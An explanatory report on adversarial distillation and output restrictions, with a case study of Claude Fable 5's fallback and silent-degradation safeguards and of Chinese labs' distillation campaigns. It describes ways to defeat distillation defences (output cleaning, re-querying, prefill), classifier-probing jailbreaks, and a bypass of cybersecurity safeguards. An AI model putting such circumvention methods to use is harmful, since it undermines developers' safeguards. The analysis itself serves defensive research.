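# Can restricting a frontier model's outputs on certain tasks stop other models from learning its capabilities?

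## What distillation takes from a model, and what an output restriction withholds

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models, mostly to make small, cheap ones that keep much of the ability of a large one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, which is training on a model's outputs without the developer's permission, often through covert access and in breach of the terms of use. The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, so it represents the companies whose models are used as teachers. In this report, an imitator is anyone who distils a model without permission.

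Developers can close an imitator's accounts or go to court. They can also use output restrictions, which change what the model gives out by refusing or rerouting requests, or by weakening, shortening or altering answers. A task restriction is an output restriction that applies only to selected kinds of request, such as cybersecurity or building AI models. How much either can protect depends on what a student model learns from text.

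### How a student learns from text

The imitator gathers some thousands of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then takes a model of its own and adjusts it until the saved answers become more probable. This second step is supervised fine-tuning. Kim and Rush described the recipe for translation models in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), and it remains the usual one. Training drives down a quantity called the loss. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, give it for whole answers; written out word by word, and averaged over the data, it is

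$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log q_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\; y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of saved prompt-and-answer pairs, $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, and $y_i$ is the teacher's answer. The answer has $T_i$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token at position $t$ is $y_{i,t}$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is all the answer tokens before it. The student's adjustable weights are $\theta$, and $q_\theta(\ldots)$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss does not include the prompt's tokens.

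Suppose the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1. That token adds about 2.3 to the sum, since the natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the token adds about 0.7. Training makes small corrections like this over millions of tokens, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would write.

The formula can be applied without access to the teacher's internals. A developer distilling its own model can do better because it sees the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible word, for example 60% to one and 30% to another, and can train the student to match them all. A paying customer sees only the word that came out. The derivation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the distribution then collapses to a single correct token, which reduces the general distillation loss to ordinary fine-tuning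 on the teacher's text. This is a poorer training signal, but the customer can still use it. In a legal commentary, LawAI objects to the word "theft" because the distiller takes no weights or source code and the model stays a black box.

A known weakness of plain fine-tuning is that the student sees only good answers and never learns which of its own habits to drop. Chen and colleagues partly fix this by pairing each teacher answer with the untrained student's own answer to the same prompt, and training the student to prefer the teacher's. An imitator can therefore improve its method without any further access to the teacher.

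### Why imitators want the reasoning

On a hard problem, current models write out a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. Imitators value the trace because it shows how to reach the answer, and every token in it adds a term to the student's loss. A trace might have two thousand tokens, while a saved answer of "42" gives the student only a token or two and no hint of the method. The Frontier Model Forum describes these traces as a prime target.

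In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared training a student model on full answers with training it on final answers alone. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, and the student was a 7-billion-weight model of the same family. The training set held 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general instruction. The student trained on full answers solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems. With the working removed from the training answers, the student solved 31.4%, fewer than before any distillation, apparently because the bare answers had taught it to skip the steps.

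Removing the working did not lower scores on Python programming tests. The student model scored 93.9% after training on the stripped answers and 91.5% after training on full ones, a difference of about four problems. Jiang explains this by saying that a program already contains its own reasoning. If that holds beyond this one pair of models, hiding the working protects least where the answer is code, as it is in much of cybersecurity and AI development.

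Imitators can also learn from outputs other than traces. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists tool-use sequences, error corrections and feedback on candidate solutions among the outputs they can collect. The Forum adds that some imitators submit reasoning for the teacher to criticise, or have it grade answers and explain the grade.

### What each restriction leaves the imitator with

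A refusal is the simplest output restriction. It withholds the answer, but the people training the imitator can recognize the refusal and drop it from the training set.

With a fallback, a weaker model answers flagged requests in place of the stronger one. Anthropic uses a fallback in its Claude Fable 5 model. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), classifiers (separate models that sort requests or answers) trigger it for topics such as cybersecurity and frontier AI development. An imitator still gets usable answers on those topics, but it is distilling the weaker model, so it cannot expect imitation alone to make its student much better than that model.

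Silent degradation means making an answer worse without telling the user. Anthropic announced this for some requests about frontier AI development and withdrew it within 48 hours, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Silent degradation is a bigger problem for an imitator than an open fallback, because the imitator can't identify the degraded answers and trains on them with the rest. Honest users can't identify them either.

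Two other kinds of restriction usually apply to every answer. Providers show a short reasoning summary instead of the full trace. They can also alter the text by paraphrasing it, planting errors, or choosing words to mislead a student model, as antidistillation sampling does. Jiang tested paraphrasing and planted errors and found that they gave little protection. A student trained on the most heavily paraphrased text scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly above the 67.8% for one trained on unaltered text. A student scored 66.6% when 30% of its training data contained wrong answers.

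Restricting all outputs and restricting only selected tasks differ mainly in which users they harm. Removing the reasoning was the only measure in Jiang's tests that clearly hurt the student, but it also cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, a drop that would make the model impossible to sell. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a proof. A researcher who wants the steps and an imitator who wants them as training data send the same request, so leaving steps out harms both. The paper describes this tradeoff as sensible only within a chosen domain, such as cybersecurity.

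A restriction on certain tasks can therefore be more severe than a restriction on all outputs, which has to be mild. But an imitator still gets the model's full-strength answers on all other tasks.

### Measuring what the student gained

A student's score after training means little on its own, since it depends on where the student started and how good the teacher is. The gap recovered puts the three figures together. It is the share of the original difference between student and teacher that the training closes:

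$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student after}-\text{student before}}{\text{teacher}-\text{student before}}$$

If a student solves 20% of a set of tasks before distillation and 44% after it, and its teacher solves 80%, the student has gained 24 of a possible 60 points, or 40% of the gap. Burns and colleagues introduced this measure, the share of the gap recovered, in 2023 for a different problem, strong models learning from weak supervisors, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to what other models can learn from a safeguarded model's outputs.

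The recovered gap turns negative if training makes the student worse, as bare answers did in Jiang's test. It is also noisy when the two models start close together. If the teacher scores 80% and the student 76%, a two-point gain by chance counts as recovering half the gap. The measure also covers only one score. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" of the teacher. A student can match the teacher's headline score and still lack other abilities, such as recovering from its own mistakes or noticing when it does not know something. A recovered gap on short coding problems is therefore weak evidence of how the student would perform on week-long engineering projects.

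The formula also includes some gains that the student would have made without the teacher, because fine-tuning on almost any relevant material can improve a model. A fair test therefore needs another copy of the student that gets the same further training without the teacher. Kaunismaa and colleagues used two such controls, one trained on answers the weak model had written itself and one on open chemistry textbooks.

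If the control in the example above rises from 20% to 35%, the training procedure accounts for 15 of the 24 points and the teacher's answers account for the other nine, or 15% of the gap. If the control had stayed at 20%, the teacher's answers would account for all 24 points, or 40% of the gap.

Measuring the restriction's own effect requires another student, trained on the teacher's unrestricted answers. If that student scores 56%, it has recovered 60% of the gap, so the restriction has cut the share recovered from 60% to 40%. A developer could truthfully report that the restriction removed a third of the benefit, and a critic that most of the benefit got through.

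### What "prevention" assumes

The claim that a task restriction prevents other models from learning a capability rests on three premises.

1. The withheld answers do not reach the imitator.
2. The permitted answers do not carry the same capability.
3. No other teacher and no other training method supplies it.

Leakage is mostly a matter of how good the classifier is and how hard people try to get round it. Scale works against the developer here. A classifier that catches 99% of forbidden requests lets through a thousand answers if an imitator sends a hundred thousand requests, and an imitator needs training data in bulk, not any one answer in particular. (Somebody who wants a single dangerous instruction is in a different position, and a classifier tuned for that person may be set wrongly for an imitator.)

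Even if a classifier blocked every restricted answer perfectly, another model might still learn the restricted capability from the permitted ones. For example, explaining how to find a memory error in one's own program takes much the same knowledge as explaining how to exploit one in somebody else's. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilling advanced coding ability could itself raise cybersecurity risk. A developer can respond by widening the restriction to related topics, but each extension denies answers to more legitimate users, until the task restriction burdens them as much as a general restriction would.

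Other sources lie largely outside the developer's control. A rival model may give the answers that this one withholds. The imitator may also learn the skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for success, with or without distilled data to start from. The first two premises are enough if the aim is only to stop anyone from learning the skill from this particular model, but keeping rivals from having the skill at all also requires that no substitute exist.

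A restriction that doesn't prevent imitation can still achieve a weaker success by making it slower or more expensive, but showing this takes different evidence. An imitator who must send twice as many requests pays roughly twice as much and is more likely to be detected. One who needs nine months instead of three releases its product six months later, which may matter a good deal in such a fast-moving field. A finding that a restriction "can be broken" doesn't measure the added expense or the delay. Nor is a lower score for a student model in one experiment evidence that the restriction prevents imitation.

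### Which imitator?

Most published tests assume an attacker who makes little effort. Jiang's "naive attacker" sends each prompt once and trains on every answer. Allouah and colleagues call the resulting model a passive student. An adaptive imitator knows or suspects that there is a defence and changes its method in response. The change can be as slight as throwing out visibly damaged answers, checking answers against a solution key, or giving more weight to the examples that help most.

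Allouah and colleagues tested the last of these on school mathematics problems, using a teacher whose text was altered by antidistillation sampling. The passive student reached 34%, compared with about 57% when the teacher was undefended. An adaptive student reached 52% using the same altered answers and no new requests. Its only change was to weight each training example by how much it would reduce errors on a separate set of problems.

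At the other extreme, the distiller is a well-funded laboratory. Javaheri and colleagues think this is the realistic case, since those accused of large-scale distillation are rival companies trying to build the best model they can. Such a laboratory filters its data, uses several teachers, and continues training after distillation, usually with reinforcement learning. It has no reason to stop at the point where researchers measure the model in an academic test.

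A defence that fails against the passive imitator will also fail against the laboratory, because the laboratory can always use the same method. But success against the passive imitator is only very weak evidence that a defence works.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a framework in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* They argue that a claim of robustness is meaningless unless it specifies the assumed attacker, which they describe by a query budget, a data budget and an interface profile. The query budget $Q$ is the total number of requests the attacker can send, and the data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts it has. The interface profile $P$ records the inputs the provider's service accepts, the processing the provider applies, and what the service returns. The framework sets no limit on what the attacker does on its own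 computers, such as cleaning data or training the student, because the provider can't control it.

They then kept antidistillation sampling as the defence and varied the attacker, using 5,231 school mathematics problems as prompts. Under the original assumptions, with one request per problem and no cleaning of the answers, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. The defended answers often ended in repeated nonsense, and deleting the repetitions recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without extra requests. Next they let the attacker ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many requests as problems, the student recovered almost fully at the three mildest of the five settings tested.

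The attacker could also fix the first word of each answer, using a feature called prefill that some providers offer and others have removed. Forcing every answer to begin with "First" added about five percentage points to the student's accuracy. Combined with enough requests, this brought the student almost back to normal at all five settings. So the same defence removes 40% of the student's accuracy or a few per cent, depending on assumptions that earlier evaluations mostly left unstated.

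The doubled budget is less generous to the attacker than it may seem, because a defence that spoils answers also makes honest customers ask again. Libon and colleagues argue that an imitator should get at least as many attempts as a customer would need to get a correct answer. At the stronger settings, that allowance alone restored nearly all of the student's accuracy. But asking again helps only if the attacker can tell that an answer is wrong. School mathematics comes with a solution key and programs come with tests, but a research plan has neither, so the experiment is a poorer guide for such tasks.

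The framework applies to task restrictions with little change. The query budget affects how many forbidden answers slip past a classifier, the data budget includes the stock of permitted prompts on neighbouring topics, and the interface profile covers whether a fallback is visible. These three quantities describe an attacker's dealings with a single teacher, so they leave out the rest of the market. Libon and colleagues account for the market when they advise setting the budgets by what an attacker could afford relative to its next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. By that standard, a restriction could lose most of its value once a competitor sells a model with the same skill.

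## Claude Fable 5: weaker answers on frontier AI development

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which it gave only to a small group of vetted partners. The two models have identical weights but differ in the classifiers that trigger Fable 5's fallback, so the pair shows how a task restriction works in a commercial product. For about two days, Fable 5 also had a restriction that users could not see.

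### The launch, the protest and the reversal

Anthropic's launch post listed three restricted areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When the classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious and warned that they would flag harmless requests, but in its early data, less than 5% of sessions fell back to Opus 4.8.

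The system card, a 319-page safety document published the same day, disclosed a fourth restricted area that the launch post left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, contains the original wording of Section 1.5, which Anthropic later replaced. The restriction covered "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads a training run over many chips, and chip design. Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively, without the user knowing, instead of handing them to another model.

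Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that a technical restriction would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

Protest began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from critics of Anthropic and from safety experts who usually agree with it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

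Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Flagged requests about frontier LLM development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity. The revised system card, dated 11 June, describes an automatic switch in Anthropic's own apps, where the user sees which model answered. API customers get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback.

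### Copying Fable 5 and using it as an engineer

Some press reports confused the two restrictions on rivals. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) presented the reversal as a change to suspected distillation requests, which would "now" fall back visibly, but they had done so since launch. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described the silent restriction as quiet rerouting to a lesser model, although Fable 5 itself was to write the weakened answers.

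The distillation fallback is aimed at attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs. An imitator may want training data on any subject, so a question's topic is weak evidence of its purpose, and a classifier has to rely on other signs, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it fears that distillation would spread near-frontier abilities to models without adequate safeguards.

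The restriction on frontier LLM development addresses direct help. For example, an engineer at a rival laboratory could use Fable 5's advice to speed up a training cluster without training a student model on its answers. Anthropic worries that such help would accelerate developers whose systems are as risky as its own but less well protected, though it says it is uncertain how severe the risk is.

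The two threats overlap when the rival also saves the engineering answers and trains on them. Restricting answers by subject withholds both the help and that training data. But it doesn't stop a rival from training on answers about mathematics and ordinary code, where the distillation classifier is the relevant barrier. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for API customers, lists separate refusal categories for help with competing models and for requests for the model's internal reasoning.

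### Three ways to weaken one kind of answer

All of the silent methods require a detector to flag requests first. Anthropic evidently had one, since it promised to improve the precision of its "detection methods", and the dispute was about what should happen after a request was flagged. The original passage listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of possible responses. Anthropic has not published how it applied them, but all three are standard techniques.

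Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. The provider could add a hidden instruction to give only textbook advice on distributed training, or delete details from the question that the model would need to answer well. This takes little compute and is easy to switch on for a single request. But it is fairly fragile, because a user may be able to get the model to reveal or ignore the hidden instruction.

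Steering vectors act inside the model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer. To build a steering vector, an engineer runs the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as expert and beginner answers about training clusters, and averages the activations at some layer for each set. Subtracting the beginner average from the expert average gives a vector $v$ that points roughly from beginner to expert. While the model answers a flagged request, the provider changes the activations $h$ at that layer to

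$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A small $\alpha$ makes the answer slightly less expert, and a large one can make it incoherent. The user's prompt stays as it was, so there is no hidden instruction to find. The difficulty is precision: the direction for skill at distributed training probably overlaps with the direction for skill at programming in general, so the model may get worse at both. (Steering can also change an answer's style, which researchers have tried as a defence against distillation.)

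Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In the most common version, low-rank adaptation, the provider replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, and only they change in training. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. To weaken one skill, the provider could train the add-on to give mediocre answers about pretraining and normal answers about everything else, then attach it only to flagged requests. This should allow finer control than a steering vector, but it requires a set of suitably mediocre answers and a test that nothing else has suffered.

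The revised system card shows that it is hard to weaken a model without side effects. Anthropic calls the first version "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. The company tracked these failures as a possible welfare concern and says the version it launched caused no increase in apparent distress. Visible reasoning failures would also show an imitator that something had interfered with the model.

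### Does silence protect better?

Anthropic's argument for hiding the safeguard was mostly about speed. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake).

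*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains how the probing works. The UK AI Security Institute had published a method called boundary-point jailbreaking, which rewrites a prompt repeatedly and uses the classifier's verdict on each version to guide the next. A visible flag reveals that verdict every time. If the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer, the search gets little information to guide it.

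A visible flag also saves an imitator most of the work of cleaning its training set. Anthropic's API now names the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another, so a few lines of code can separate Fable 5's answers from the fallback's. The flag also shows the imitator which subjects it must learn from another model.

The harm that silently weakened answers would do to a student model depends on which answers the imitator collects. A random sample of Fable 5's traffic would contain about three weakened answers in 10,000. Jiang's student barely suffered from a far larger share of planted errors, so three in 10,000 would make no measurable difference. An imitator who wanted a student that can build language models would be worse off, because most of the answers on that subject might be weak. The student would then learn to give weaker answers, and its makers might blame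 the way they trained it.

A laboratory may be able to detect weakened answers. One reader of the essay predicted that Chinese developers would need only a few hours to study the pattern and would then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen full-strength answers on AI research may not recognise the weakened ones.

Which of them is right probably depends on the task. A laboratory can run code for a training cluster and measure its speed, or send the same problem to Opus 4.8 and a competitor's model to see whether Fable 5 does better. It can also disguise the problem as something unrelated to language models and compare Fable 5's answers to the two versions. These checks work less well for advice on which research idea to pursue, because there is no quick way to measure its quality. A third reader's experience suggests that such differences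 are hard to notice. After the reversal, Fable 5 passed that reader's request about possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper to Opus 4.8, and the reader thought the work was good enough that they would have missed the switch without the notice.

Anthropic had also announced the policy and named the subjects, so a well-funded imitator could have dropped those subjects without testing anything. Hiding the weakening from users would therefore have made it harder to train other models in AI development using Fable 5, perhaps much harder for small imitators, but would not have stopped a large laboratory. The essay gives another reason for doubt. If hidden weakening is harder to get round, it is odd that Anthropic did not use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which it considers more dangerous.

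This gain is uncertain, and the restriction hurts honest users first because they can't report a mistaken flag they never saw. When users could see flags, their complaints helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise. The essay's author also feared that a hidden restriction could widen without outsiders noticing, since they might mistake a drop in quality for an ordinary fault.

Much AI safety research involves training models or studying their internals. This is close to frontier LLM development, and a classifier may not be able to tell the two apart. The author asked friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the restriction. Almost none knew, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. The restriction was meant for 0.03% of traffic, but it deterred researchers whose requests may never have triggered it.

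In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to filter openly, but called a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned". He later welcomed the change to a visible fallback but said it did not fully restore trust. Mowshowitz similarly thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from developing models with Fable 5, but had made a serious mistake in hiding the restriction.

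Telling users about the restriction also had a drawback. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. This fits Anthropic's earlier argument for not telling users, which was that once people can probe a classifier, it must also catch more requests that resemble the ones it is meant to stop. More users then get a weaker model, but they know about it and can take the work elsewhere.

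### What the restrictions cost users and imitators

The most detailed figures come from independent evaluators and mainly reflect the cybersecurity and biology classifiers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares their results. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused, and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second, which moved it from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index of useful work, its score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

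The restrictions therefore mostly hurt people who work in the flagged subjects, and how much depended on whether they accepted answers from a substitute model. A chemist who accepted them still got excellent answers, though many came from Opus 4.8. One whose software had no fallback set up got no answer to a large share of questions.

Long tasks were affected more because a single flag partway through could switch the rest of the task to another model. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on extended practical work, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined rate of 22.0%. Opus 4.8 on its own passed 15.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the full set. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the five-point drop does not isolate the fallback's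 effect. The combined rate would also have been lower if 35% of tasks had been diverted, so the evaluators probably counted refusals and diversions differently.

Even the visible fallback was easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because of a different safeguard. Under a new rule, Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

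Anthropic's own results let us estimate how much of the stronger model's advantage still reached the public. Mythos 5 represents the unrestricted model, and Opus 4.8 represents what a user would get if every request fell back to it. The last column shows Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 as a share of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

| Programming test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of lead kept |
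|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% | 93% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 30% |

The two SWE-bench tests ask a model to fix real problems in existing software, and the restrictions withheld almost nothing there. An imitator who wanted Fable 5's skill at everyday software engineering could buy answers at nearly full strength unless the distillation classifier caught them. Terminal-Bench sets tasks on a computer's command line, where ordinary administration and security work look much alike. The safeguards were triggered in 20.9% of trials, and Fable 5 lost most of its lead. If the lead had shrunk only in proportion to the share of trials with fallbacks, Fable 5 would have scored about 87%. Fable 5 may have been furthest ahead on the flagged tasks, though with 445 trials some of the difference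 could be chance.

Another of Anthropic's tests, FrontierSWE, is closer to AI development. Its 17 very long engineering problems include some machine-learning research, such as designing a new method for updating a model's weights during training. Fable 5 came first, with an average rank of 2.12 against 3.26 for Opus 4.8. That average covers all 17 problems, so it does not show how Fable 5 did on the research ones. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a narrow restriction on frontier LLM development also removes the general engineering ability that such work requires, which a student model could learn from permitted answers.

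Wider classifiers reduce that problem but also block legitimate requests. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from only its executable and documentation. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score for it because the cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task. Understanding AI's reporter found that, at launch, the biology classifier flagged even the question "What is protein?"

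### Later versions

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered this as evidence that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. It also means the restriction protected very little on work of this kind, since an imitator could have trained on the outputs of any of those other models instead.

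Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic attributes such errors to a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block many requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also withholds some answers to related requests, from which a model trained to imitate Fable 5 might learn the restricted skill.

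Since then Anthropic has loosened some restrictions. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, had fewer cybersecurity false positives than Fable 5 at launch and let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to its system card. Anthropic did not change the biology safeguards. The restriction on AI development has remained through Fable 5.2 and is still visible. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says it covers a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. The examples given in June included pretraining pipelines, which this list omits. Both lists are only examples, so the omission may not reflect a change in what the classifier blocks.

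Anthropic has become stricter about attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which it now blocks without switching to a fallback model. It also charges for refused requests of this kind, and for those about biology or frontier LLM development, even when the customer receives no output. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards, and that it chose these categories because their false-positive rates were low as of September 2026. The charge makes it more expensive to probe a visible classifier thousands of times, which partly answers the original argument for a hidden one, though a wealthy laboratory could presumably afford it.

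Requests about frontier LLM development now fall back to Claude Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity still fall back to Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as better than Fable at many tasks. An imitator who collects only fallback answers on AI development can therefore learn from a stronger model than in June. The restriction now withholds only whatever lead the newest Fable model has over Opus 5 on that work.

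## Zhipu and the 2026 distillation campaigns against Claude

An imitator that cannot get full-strength answers from one model can turn to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that trades abroad as Z.ai, did this in 2026 when it wanted training data on cybersecurity. The episode is the best-documented field test of a task restriction so far. The imitator was a working laboratory, and it wanted answers on one of the subjects that Fable's classifiers cover. Anthropic, the source of this account, built the safeguards and competes with Zhipu.

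### Zhipu gives up on Fable

Zhipu was preparing GLM 5.3, a new version of its main model. Its researchers turned public datasets of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges. Each challenge hides a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and producing the string proves that a break-in worked. The researchers then needed a strong model to solve the challenges so that they could train on its solutions.

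Zhipu employees tried Fable first. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, which refuse flagged requests or pass them to a weaker model, degraded the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Anthropic then saw the employees switch to two other models because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Another US laboratory's top model solved the challenges, and Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, mostly graded the solutions.

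This is good evidence that a task restriction can keep the withheld answers from an imitator. A capable laboratory wanted Fable's cybersecurity answers in bulk but could not get enough of them to make the effort worthwhile. The restriction was visible, so Anthropic did not need to hide it to stop a determined imitator, at least in cybersecurity.

Anthropic does not give enough detail to establish how strong the restriction was. It does not say how many cybersecurity answers Zhipu obtained before giving up, or when the attempt took place, so Zhipu may have faced either the original June classifier or the stricter one from July. Zhipu also had an alternative, and a laboratory without one might have kept trying until it got past the restriction.

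Zhipu did not go without the capability. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, the company states that Zhipu distilled the cybersecurity skills of leading US models. What the restriction cost Zhipu was the difference between Fable and the next-best teacher. If training closes a share $r$ of the gap between a student that scores $s$ and a teacher that scores $T$, the student ends up at $s + r(T-s)$. Replacing Fable, with an unrestricted score of $F$, by a substitute that scores $G$ therefore lowers the student's final score by

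$$r(F-G)$$

as long as $r$ is the same for both teachers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the student starts at 50%, Fable would score 80% and the substitute scores 70%, and that training closes 60% of the gap. The student would reach 68% with Fable and reaches 62% with the substitute. The restriction has then removed six of the 18 points that Fable would have added.

The real loss may have been smaller or larger, since nobody has published Zhipu's scores with each teacher. It was probably close to zero on some tasks, such as finding the vulnerabilities from Amazon's bypass, since GPT-5.5 and other models also found them.

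The choice of Opus 4.6 is awkward for Anthropic in particular. If a developer guards its newest model most heavily but keeps selling older ones with lighter safeguards, imitators can use the older models instead. Grading may also be harder to restrict than hacking, because a request to grade someone else's solution looks less dangerous than a request to write one. But grades are valuable to an imitator, who can use them to choose which solutions to train on and as rewards in reinforcement learning.

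### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

Anthropic first published figures on these campaigns in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

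The September figures were far higher. Anthropic had found campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February and gave minimum totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that the campaigns by Alibaba and Moonshot ran for the full three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
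| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, or 12 times the February total. The two totals don't show how much distillation grew, because Anthropic gave no periods for the February campaigns and its September figures cover only certain weeks for some companies. By September, Anthropic also had more experience of tracing traffic to particular companies. But it attributed 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in the whole of the February disclosure, an increase too large to be explained by differences in counting alone.

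The totals also include exchanges that never became training examples. Zhipu used most of its traffic in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

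Such forwarding is a problem for any classifier that looks for signs of distillation in a request, because requests from real customers may contain nothing suspicious. A classifier that looks for a forbidden subject, such as breaking into a server, still works, because the subject is the same whoever sends the request.

Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, had little to do with Fable's restricted subjects. Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning on software engineering and other long, practical tasks from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and used the transcripts to help train three versions of its Qwen models. It also had Claude help build its training infrastructure and research new model designs. Fable's restriction on AI development covers similar work, but it does not apply to those two Opus models.

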